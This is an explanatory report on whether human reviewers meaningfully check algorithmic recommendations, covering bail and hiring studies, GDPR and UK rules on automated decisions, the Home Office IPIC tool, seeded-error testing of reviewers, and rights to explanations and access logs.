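Another approach is to show the judge the recommendation in only some cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The system, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score risk. In each of 1,891 cases, the judge could demand cash bail or release the defendant without payment.

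| Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Release, against a recommendation of bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Bail, against a recommendation of release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation about three-quarters of the time when the judge saw it, and almost as often when the judge did not. Most of the "accepted" entries in a log of these cases would therefore record decisions that the judge would have made anyway, rather than deference to the recommendation.

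Random assignment also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, and in each group the same unknown number, *N*, would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The judge releases 560 of these *N* defendants without bail in the group with recommendations and 550 in the other group. The number who faced needless bail is *N* − 560 in one group and *N* − 550 in the other, so the recommendations spared ten people needless bail, whatever *N* is. The opposite error, releasing someone who then commits misconduct, can be counted directly in both groups.

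In the trial, the recommendations did not significantly change either kind of error. They also didn't noticeably improve the judge's choices about which ones to override. The results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, but the estimates are fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the system, deciding alone, would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. Among the cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the system recommended bail in 36% and the judge set it in 25%. A system that demands bail more often will usually demand it needlessly more often, even if it is just as good at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and an algorithm at the same release rate, so their finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm doesn't contradict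 this estimate. Both results are relevant to a court, because a judge who always follows the recommendations adopts the system's strictness as well as its ranking of defendants by risk.

The researchers ran the same test on the language model Llama 3, giving it the information that the risk score uses and asking it to choose between bail and release. It too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this result no longer shows what they can do. The test also doesn't show how well a judge would correct a model's mistakes, because it only compares the two. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes closer to testing that, but it did not measure whether people's other corrections improved the coding agent's work.

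### Hiring managers who overrule a test

In hiring, more frequent overrides seem to go with worse decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

Hoffman and colleagues define an "exception" as a manager hiring someone with a lower test rating while someone with a higher rating went unhired. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies, and this exception rate averaged 22%. People hired after firms introduced the test stayed in the job about 25% longer. But when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, new hires stayed for 6–7% less time.

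Firms sometimes hired an applicant whom a manager had passed over a month or more earlier, so the researchers could see some outcomes that are usually missing. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellow ones, though the 4% difference could be due to chance. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the applicants they passed over should have done worse than the exceptions.

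A manager might reasonably prefer a fast worker who leaves early to a slow one who stays. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. A more serious weakness is that they couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The main result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

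Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with more complex tasks. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. They also cite a 2022 study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

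### Child welfare and discrimination

Studies of child welfare are more favourable to human judgement. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screening reports of abuse or neglect often rejected erroneous risk scores. These errors are a useful test because researchers know what the system should have shown, but rejecting an erroneous score doesn't prove the final decision was right for the child. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues found workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities that the algorithm would have produced on its own. This is good evidence about equal treatment, but a smaller disparity could come from better decisions, worse decisions or a mixture.

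The trial by Grimon and Mills comes closer to measuring what happened to children, and it also suggests that workers contribute something that the algorithm doesn't.

Other experiments found that people intervened on the wrong recommendations. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiments, professionals were as likely to accept unfair recommendations as fair ones. If a council's caseworkers did the same, the council could still have a normal number of overrides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a more worrying result by Sele and Chugunova, whose participants were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate.

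### Why the results differ

Whether overrides improve decisions depends partly on how much useful information people have that the system lacks. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video link and generally took less than five minutes, so they had little chance to discover anything that would justify an override. A caseworker who can telephone an employer has a much better chance, and a child-welfare worker may know a family's history. But more information also gives people more opportunities to be distracted by irrelevant details.

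People can learn to tell useful information from noise only if they find out how their decisions turned out. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may not have noticed that those they hired as exceptions left early. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who committed misconduct. The council could similarly tell caseworkers which of their overrides an independent check confirmed, but feedback only on overrides would leave out the errors caseworkers accepted.

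The quality of the system also matters. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's scoring system with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the estimated share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%.

Sometimes reviewers have personal reasons to agree with the system. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. One interpretation is that judges are more willing to release someone if they can share the blame with an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual behaviour. In an override log, judges would appear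 to trust the algorithm more before an election, although the algorithm may not have become any more trustworthy.

Studies measure success differently, and the choice of measure can change the result. Bail researchers often count new arrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers are around. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in missed court dates. The result can also depend on whether researchers use a rate or a total. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the judges had released every defendant, the misconduct rate among released defendants would have fallen from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because the judges released only 83% of defendants, releasing everyone would have raised the total from about 132 cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants to about 147, with 170 fewer people in jail.

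### Mercy, legality and fairness

Measures of accuracy can't settle whether keeping 170 people out of jail justifies 15 more cases of misconduct, because that is a moral question. Critics can therefore object that studies of overrides treat a disagreement about aims as an error. For example, a judge might release a risky defendant because jail would leave three children without a caregiver. If the defendant then misses court, the study counts the release as the judge's error.

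The bail researchers first reply that the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. This reply is strong on whether judges did the job the law gave them, but weaker on whether they can predict misconduct. The researchers concede that a judge with other aims might do badly for reasons unrelated to prediction.

They also tested some of those other aims. Judges might care more about violent crime than missed court dates, but 91% of them still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain why the others did badly. Most judges also did worse than the algorithm within each group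 when the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

These tests make it unlikely that hidden aims explain most of the gap, but they don't rule out every kind of mercy. For example, they didn't include parents as a group. Comparing judges at the same release rate removes differences in general leniency, but it doesn't account for a judge who releases a particular parent instead of a safer defendant without children.

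Ben-Michael and colleagues address aims more openly by calculating how the best choice depends on the relative harm of each error. If needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court, the judge is clearly preferable to the system alone. If the concern is releasing someone who commits a violent crime, the threshold falls to 0.35. Below these values, the data don't show which is better. People who disagree about bail can use these figures to see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

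Legality is less of a problem for the benefits office than for a court trying to predict behaviour, because the law largely determines the correct result. If the system ignores a rule that entitles the claimant to help, an override that applies the rule is both lawful and accurate. Mercy matters only where the rules leave the caseworker a choice, such as whether to make an extra payment for hardship. It would help if the log distinguished overrides that apply a rule from those that use discretion, because a colleague can check "job ended in March" against a letter, but has to judge "hardship" against the purpose of the payment and what other claimants received.

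That comparison matters because a merciful override can be unfair to the people who don't get one. Sentencing judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so they have more room for mercy than bail judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the algorithm advised, but black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than it advised. Even if a judge sincerely recorded "family circumstances" as the reason for each lenient sentence, the court would have to compare many cases to find out whether black defendants with similar families received the same leniency.

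## Telling real review from formal approval

Data protection law distinguishes between a caseworker who studied the file before accepting a system's recommendation to refuse and one who never opened it, even if their log entries are identical. If the caseworker approved the refusal without any real review, EU and UK law treat it as a decision that a machine made alone. An organisation therefore needs evidence that its reviewers really review cases, above all when they agree with the system.

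### The legal test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

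The easiest cases involve no human review. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports an €825 million fine against Uber under Article 22. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes what is probably the same case without naming the company. A system deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without anyone assessing the cases. 171 people complained, and the company could still appeal.

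The word "solely" is harder to apply when a person clicked something. In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in an earlier case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber's staff had been involved, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown their qualifications and knowledge.

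The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, which could explain it.

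The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. This suggests reliance on the score, but people can also agree with a system without relying on it, as the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial often did.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rule for law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has used the same wording since an amendment took full effect on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying that rule's test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

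In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that involvement is meaningful if a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. It is not meaningful if the person applies the system's result without properly considering whether it is appropriate. The ICO's examples suggest that a caseworker's involvement fails this test if they have full authority but never open the files. The test assumes that a competent person with authority can correct the system, which the scholar Ben Green disputes in a critique of oversight policies.

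In the EU, a decision that fails the test is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The UK generally allows such decisions, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records, but organisations must tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An organisation that can claim meaningful human involvement avoids these duties, so it has a reason to overstate how thorough its review was, as does a publisher that leaves off an AI label because an editor reviewed the text.

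The ICO consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026 and planned a final version for the summer, but a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

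### Two kinds of review in one hiring process

Much of that evidence comes from recruitment. The ICO spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*) and published a report on the subject on 31 March 2026 (Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*). Many employers automatically score applicants on things such as written answers or skills tests, then ask a hiring manager to look at the scores and choose who advances.

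The ICO concluded that most of the employers were using their tools to make solely automated decisions, although they believed the tools only supported human ones. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show what they had done to prevent this when many people applied.

In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate green, amber or red, and the manager can also read every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all of the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. A green candidate in the same competition may have received a thorough human review.

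An employer that looked only at averages could easily miss this. Suppose the tool rates 200 applications, 40 of them green, 60 amber and 100 red. Green means the tool recommends an interview, red means it recommends rejection, and amber means it makes no recommendation. The manager spends ten minutes on each green application, three minutes on each amber one and six seconds on each red one, then interviews 15 of the green candidates and none of the red ones.

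| Rating | Applications | Time per application | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 40 | 10 minutes | 25 (63%) |
| Amber | 60 | 3 minutes | No recommendation |
| Red | 100 | 6 seconds | 0 |
| All | 200 | About 3 minutes | 25 of 140 (18%) |

Half of the applicants got hardly any attention. This is visible only in the separate rows, because three minutes per application and an override rate of 18% suggest an attentive manager. The zero in the red row doesn't prove that any of those rejections were wrong, but if some were, the manager had almost no chance of noticing.

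The ICO's findings don't measure how common the problem is. The employers took part voluntarily, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), and *Meaningful human involvement* doesn't give the number of employers whose managers neglected low scorers. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they had automated rejections entirely.

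Employers cannot count the people who designed the scoring as human reviewers. The ICO accepts that managers and psychologists help to set the weights, but they do so long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular applicant's result. An employer has to either provide meaningful human involvement for every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. For a job with 2,000 applicants, applying the safeguards may be more honest, because a real review of every application would take about 167 hours at five minutes each.

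### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It applies rules to people's records to recommend which case an official should consider next and for what action. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the IPIC tool after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and backlogs from simply accepting the tool's recommendations.

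On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses when reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so the Home Office may in some cases be making solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22. The complaint also covers other matters, such as how little migrants learn about the tools.

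The Home Office had already answered much of this in an earlier freedom of information case, which the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) describes. The department said it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate and has no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation doesn't put the action into effect, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also said that IPIC only suggests which cases to prioritise, not whether to grant someone's application or bail.

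The two sides disagree about what the tool does and how officials use it. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportations. Both descriptions could be accurate if IPIC flags someone's bail conditions for an official to review without recommending what they should be. That would have a smaller effect than recommending that a claim be refused, but it could still determine whom the Home Office pursues first.

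In the 2024 notice, the ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. This is limited evidence of how officials use IPIC, because the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents. It relied on the department's explanation and user guides, and did not observe officials at work or examine a sample of their decisions. The later complaint asks the ICO to apply data protection law to the way people use the tool.

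Privacy International's page on the complaint lists no outcome. If the complaint succeeds, the Home Office could be banned from using the algorithms unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly. In its March 2026 strategy update, the ICO promises conclusions later in the year on automated decisions in central government, but the update does not mention IPIC.

On the available evidence, the design gives officials a reason to accept recommendations, but nobody outside the Home Office knows how strongly they respond to it. Encouragement in a user guide is weak evidence of what people do under pressure, and the rejection rate alone wouldn't show how much the design influences them. The Home Office could find out by requiring reasons for acceptances as well as rejections in a randomly chosen half of its teams. If those teams then reject many more recommendations than the others, the present design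 is probably suppressing disagreement.

### How logging changes what reviewers do

The benefits office could create the same problem by logging only overrides, or by requiring a reason only for them. Suppose a caseworker has to decide 48 claims in an eight-hour day, which allows ten minutes for each, and explaining an override takes another five. Explaining ten overrides would take 50 minutes, enough time to decide five more claims. A caseworker who mildly doubts a refusal then has a good reason to accept it anyway.

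Overriding also exposes the caseworker to criticism. If the log contains reasons only for overrides, a supervisor reading it can find fault only with caseworkers who disagreed with the system. A caseworker who wrongly accepted a refusal has written no reasons for the supervisor to examine, and can say that the system recommended the refusal.

Asking caseworkers to explain overrides helps the provider find faults and discourages caseworkers from rejecting recommendations because they dislike the machine. So the council shouldn't drop the requirement, but it could make agreement take about as much effort as disagreement. Requiring a reason for every acceptance would do this in principle, but after a few weeks many of the reasons would probably read "agree with system". Prescribers at the Alabama hospital often picked a meaningless reason from the menu for their overrides.

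A better rule might require a caseworker who refuses a claim to name the fact that justifies the refusal, whatever the system recommended. The extra work would depend on what happens to the claimant. The council could also ask for reasons for a random tenth of acceptances. With 900 acceptances a month and five minutes for each reason, that would take seven and a half hours a month.

Requiring a minimum override rate can make decisions less accurate. Managers who worry about rubber-stamping might tell caseworkers to override at least 5% of recommendations. If the system gets only 2% wrong, 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors, but caseworkers have to make 50 overrides. Even if they catch all 20 errors, they have to override 30 correct recommendations to reach the target. That would leave 30 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed anything.

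If *t* is the target override rate and *e* is the system's error rate, a target above *e* forces caseworkers to get at least *t* − *e* of all cases wrong. Once *t* is more than twice *e*, even perfect reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Caseworkers would more likely meet the target with trivial overrides, such as changing an award from €80 to €81. The Home Office is therefore right not to set targets for rejections. But its statement doesn't cover targets for the number of cases handled, which can discourage careful review just as much.

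### Five ways to test a reviewer

The council needs evidence that caseworkers can't produce simply by clicking differently. There are at least five ways to get some.

| Test | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether there was time for a review | Very little if the software already keeps times | An open file is not necessarily one that anybody is reading |
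| Decision before the recommendation | How often the recommendation changes the reviewer's mind | A full decision on every case | Reviewers may rush the first decision or cling to it |
| Blind second review of accepted cases | How many errors the reviewer missed | A second decision on each sampled case | The second reviewer may be wrong too |
| Recommendations withheld at random | How much recommendations change decisions overall | Some cases go without the system's help | A large effect may be good or bad |
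| Seeded errors | The catch rate for planted errors | Designing the errors and keeping them from doing harm | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Review times are most useful for showing that no real review took place. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting, but nobody can study a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Long times are weak evidence of real review, because a caseworker who knows that managers look for short times can leave the file open.

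If caseworkers record a decision before they see the system's recommendation, the log has two entries for each claim. When a caseworker switches from "award" to "refuse" after seeing the recommendation, the council can check whether the switch was right. But the procedure also changes how people decide. Fogliato and colleagues tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Caseworkers could therefore accept fewer wrong recommendations but also override more that are right. The council would also lose much of the time the system was supposed to save.

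Most override logs don't show which errors caseworkers accepted. This is their largest gap, and a blind second review fills it. The second reviewer must see neither the recommendation nor the first decision. For example, the careful caseworker accepted 902 of 1,000 recommendations and overrode 98, and a check confirmed 80 of the overrides. A colleague then decided a random 200 of the accepted claims again and found 4 errors. That suggests about 18 errors among all 902, so the caseworker's catch rate is roughly 80/(80 + 18), or 82%. Because the sample contained only 4 errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 64% and 92%.

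The second reviewer's own mistakes can easily outnumber the few real errors. In a sample of 200 claims, a reviewer who wrongly decides 3% would add about six false errors to the four real ones, so a third person should settle the disagreements. A second review also wouldn't reveal an error that neither reviewer could see. If both screens show only total earnings, neither reviewer will know when the job ended.

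Withholding recommendations at random, as in the bail trial, comes closest to measuring whether reviewers "draw strongly" on a system. Among claims the system would refuse, if caseworkers refuse 70% without seeing the recommendation and 90% when they see it, the recommendation raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. This average doesn't show which claimants were affected or whether the extra refusals were correct. Caseworkers may also take more care when they see no recommendation, which would make the system's influence look larger than it is.

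### Seeded errors in airport screening

Seeding errors is the most direct way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because the council knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way, and airports have used the same method for decades.

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, and almost none contain a weapon. A technique called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should press a button to report it. The software then tells the screener that the threat was artificial, or that they missed it, and stores the result. Missing the threat puts nobody at risk because it was never in the bag.

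One reason to plant threats is that people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A caseworker who checks a very accurate system also rarely sees an error, though reading a benefits file is a different task from searching an image. Planting errors makes them less rare and may keep reviewers more alert. But the catch rate is then measured while errors are being planted, and it could fall once the council stops.

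Screeners' results also depend heavily on how the testers hide the weapons, so a checkpoint that does well in a simple test may do terribly in a realistic one. In tests by the US aviation regulator, screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects that agents carried through checkpoints in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance* (2000). It also reported that screeners did worse as the tests came closer to what a real attacker might do. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those teams tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result doesn't measure X-ray screening alone.

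In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether airports can use projected threats to assess individual screeners. They recommended combining data until the sample is large enough, using a large library of images that represents the objects screeners have to find, and accounting for each image's difficulty, since a knife is much easier to recognise from the side than end-on. A benefits office would face the same problems with sample size, representative test cases and varying difficulty.

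### What 40 out of 50 shows

Suppose the council plants 50 claims with wrong recommendations among the real ones over several months, and caseworkers override the recommendation in 40 of the planted claims. The estimated catch rate is 80%. With only 50 planted claims, the true rate for errors like these could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

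With 160 caught out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%. The interval for an individual caseworker is usually far too wide to be useful. If ten caseworkers share the 50 planted errors equally, one who catches four out of five has an interval of about 38% to 96%. The council could reasonably use the combined result to assess its procedure, but it shouldn't discipline anyone for missing two errors out of five.

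The interval covers only the role of chance, not the possibility that the planted errors differ from real ones. Suppose 35 of the 50 were easy, such as earnings that someone had obviously typed with an extra zero, and 15 were hard, such as an end date in the third attachment. Caseworkers caught 33 of the easy ones (94%) and 7 of the hard ones (47%), which makes 40 in total. If 70% of the system's real errors are hard, the catch rate for real errors is about

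0.3 × 94% + 0.7 × 47% = 61%.

This is below the interval, and planting more errors of the same kind would only make the council more confident in the wrong figure.

Planted errors that caseworkers can recognise also inflate the measured catch rate. The fictional claimants might all have new case numbers, or arrive on the first Monday of the month. If caseworkers recognise 25 of the 50 planted errors and override them all, they need to catch only 15 of the other 25 to score 80%, although their catch rate for errors they don't recognise as a test is 60%. More generally, if they recognise a share *r* of the planted errors and always override those, a true catch rate of *d* will appear as *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

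The council could make the test more realistic by copying errors that appeals or second reviews have uncovered and changing the personal details. This sample would still be biased, because it would leave out errors that nobody has found. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. If a caseworker would normally telephone the employer, a fictional claim needs someone to answer the phone, or the caseworker will lose a chance to catch the error that they would have in a real case.

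Unlike a gun image projected onto an airport scan, a planted claim could have real consequences if the council forgets to remove it, so the software has to stop it before it triggers a payment or a letter. Inventing claimants is also safer than altering a real person's recommendation, which could lead to a wrongful refusal if the process failed. Staff should know that the council plants errors, but not when or where.

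Where the errors are planted also matters. In the recruitment example, an employer that planted unsuitable candidates among the green applications would find that the manager catches most of them, but it would learn nothing about the red applications. To test those, it would have to plant strong candidates with red ratings, and a manager who spends six seconds on each would probably miss nearly all of them. Even a high catch rate among the red applications would be an average, whereas the ICO expects meaningful involvement in the decision about each candidate. The catch rate can support an employer's claim about how it normally reviews applications, but it can't show that anyone read a particular rejected applicant's answers.

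Finally, the council has to measure false overrides, by planting correct refusals or identifying them through independent checks. Otherwise a caseworker who turned every recommended refusal into an award would get a perfect score.

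## Labels and logs beside other accountability instruments

Even a council whose caseworkers catch most errors will sometimes refuse a valid claim. Suppose the council is again in an EU country, but this time the caseworker accepted the system's recommendation to refuse. The system had counted earnings from the job that ended in March, and the caseworker's screen showed only a total. On 14 May the council sent the refusal letter, with "Produced with the help of AI" at the foot. The claimant now needs someone to explain the refusal and someone with the power to reverse it.

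### Who answers to whom

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. It doesn't need the power to punish. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. But consequences must be possible, even if only bad publicity, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

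Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, which doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. By this standard, the label on the letter provides a little transparency and no accountability. The claimant learns that the council used AI but not whom to ask about it, and the council doesn't have to justify anything. Where the law requires a label, an authority can fine an organisation for leaving it off, but the organisation then answers only for the missing label and not for its decision.

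An override log comes closer, but the actor is usually the caseworker and the forum is the caseworker's supervisor. The supervisor can read the entry, ask why the caseworker accepted the refusal, and take disciplinary action. The log doesn't require the managers who bought the system to explain themselves to anyone. It helps hold the council accountable only if someone outside the office obtains it and can act on it.

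The table compares the two records with six other instruments.

| Instrument | When it acts | Who sees it | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | When someone reads the content | Any reader | Did AI help to make this? | How the council decided the claim |
| Override log | At each decision | Staff, and outsiders who get access | What did the system recommend, and what did the reviewer decide? | Whether an accepted recommendation was right |
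| Explanation | After a decision, on request | The person affected | What part did the system play, and why this result? | Faults that the person can't recognise |
| Appeal | After someone challenges a decision | The parties and the tribunal | Was this decision right? | People who don't appeal |
| Independent audit | At intervals | The auditors, and often the public | Does the system work across many cases? | Cases and systems outside the audit |
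| Incident report | After someone notices harm or a risk | The provider and the regulator | What went wrong, and should use stop? | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Impact assessment | Before use | The organisation, and the public if it publishes the result | What could go wrong, and what would prevent it? | Faults that nobody foresaw |
| Public register | While the system is in use | Anyone who looks | Which systems does the organisation use? | Unregistered systems and individual decisions |

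### Asking for an explanation

The label may at least prompt the claimant to ask whether a machine refused the claim. EU law contains two rights to an answer.

The newer one is in the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A good answer would let the claimant spot the mistake at once. It would explain that the system recommended refusal because earnings exceeded the limit, that it counted earnings for April, and that a caseworker accepted the recommendation.

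The older right is in the GDPR and covers decisions made solely by automated means. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

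The case also suggests that the right can be hard to enforce. An Austrian court had ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not explaining its assessment. The customer had to return to court to get that decision enforced, and the second court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right. Scholars writing for AlgoSoc conclude that it matters only when someone has no such right under the GDPR. The claimant can therefore rely on the GDPR if the caseworker approved the refusal without any real review, and on the AI Act if the review was meaningful. The claimant can't know which happened, so it makes sense to cite both laws.

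It is unclear whether the newer right can be used yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's amended dates. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III until 2 December 2027. A council that didn't want to explain a decision could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then.

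### Getting hold of the log

An explanation is the council's own account of what happened. To check it, the claimant needs the log, which the council has no general duty to publish. The most relevant judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, concerns a Finnish bank, Pankki S. J.M., a customer and employee of the bank, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked at it, when and why. The bank explained that its internal auditors had been investigating a possible conflict of interest, but refused to name anyone.

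In 2023, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to know when and why their data was consulted. They can learn the employees' names only if this is essential to exercising their own rights effectively, and if the employees' rights are taken into account. J.M. doubted the bank's stated purpose but didn't claim that the staff had acted without authority. The Court referred him to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs from the bank to check that purpose.

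The ruling could help the claimant considerably. If the council's records show that no one opened the file between the day the claim arrived and the refusal on 14 May, that is strong evidence that no one read it. The claimant can probably also obtain the system's recommendation and the caseworker's reason, because the Court's definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person. But a council may store these in a different database from the access log, and a request that mentions only one may miss the other.

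The claimant rarely needs the caseworker's name. The caseworker's training and authority are more useful for judging whether the review was meaningful. The council could release these details under a code such as "reviewer 17". If it kept the same code across entries, an auditor could compare reviewers and identify one who approves everything, while staff would be protected from angry claimants. A name might be essential if, for example, the claimant suspects that a former partner handled the claim.

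A right of access doesn't help if the council has already deleted the log. J.M. made his request about four and a half years after the consultations, and the bank could still account for them. Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, the benefits office could delete the automatic log of the May refusal in November, unless the system's purpose or another law requires it to keep the log longer. Keeping names and personal details forever would create its own risks. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full entries until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over, then replace the identities with codes and keep the rest for audits.

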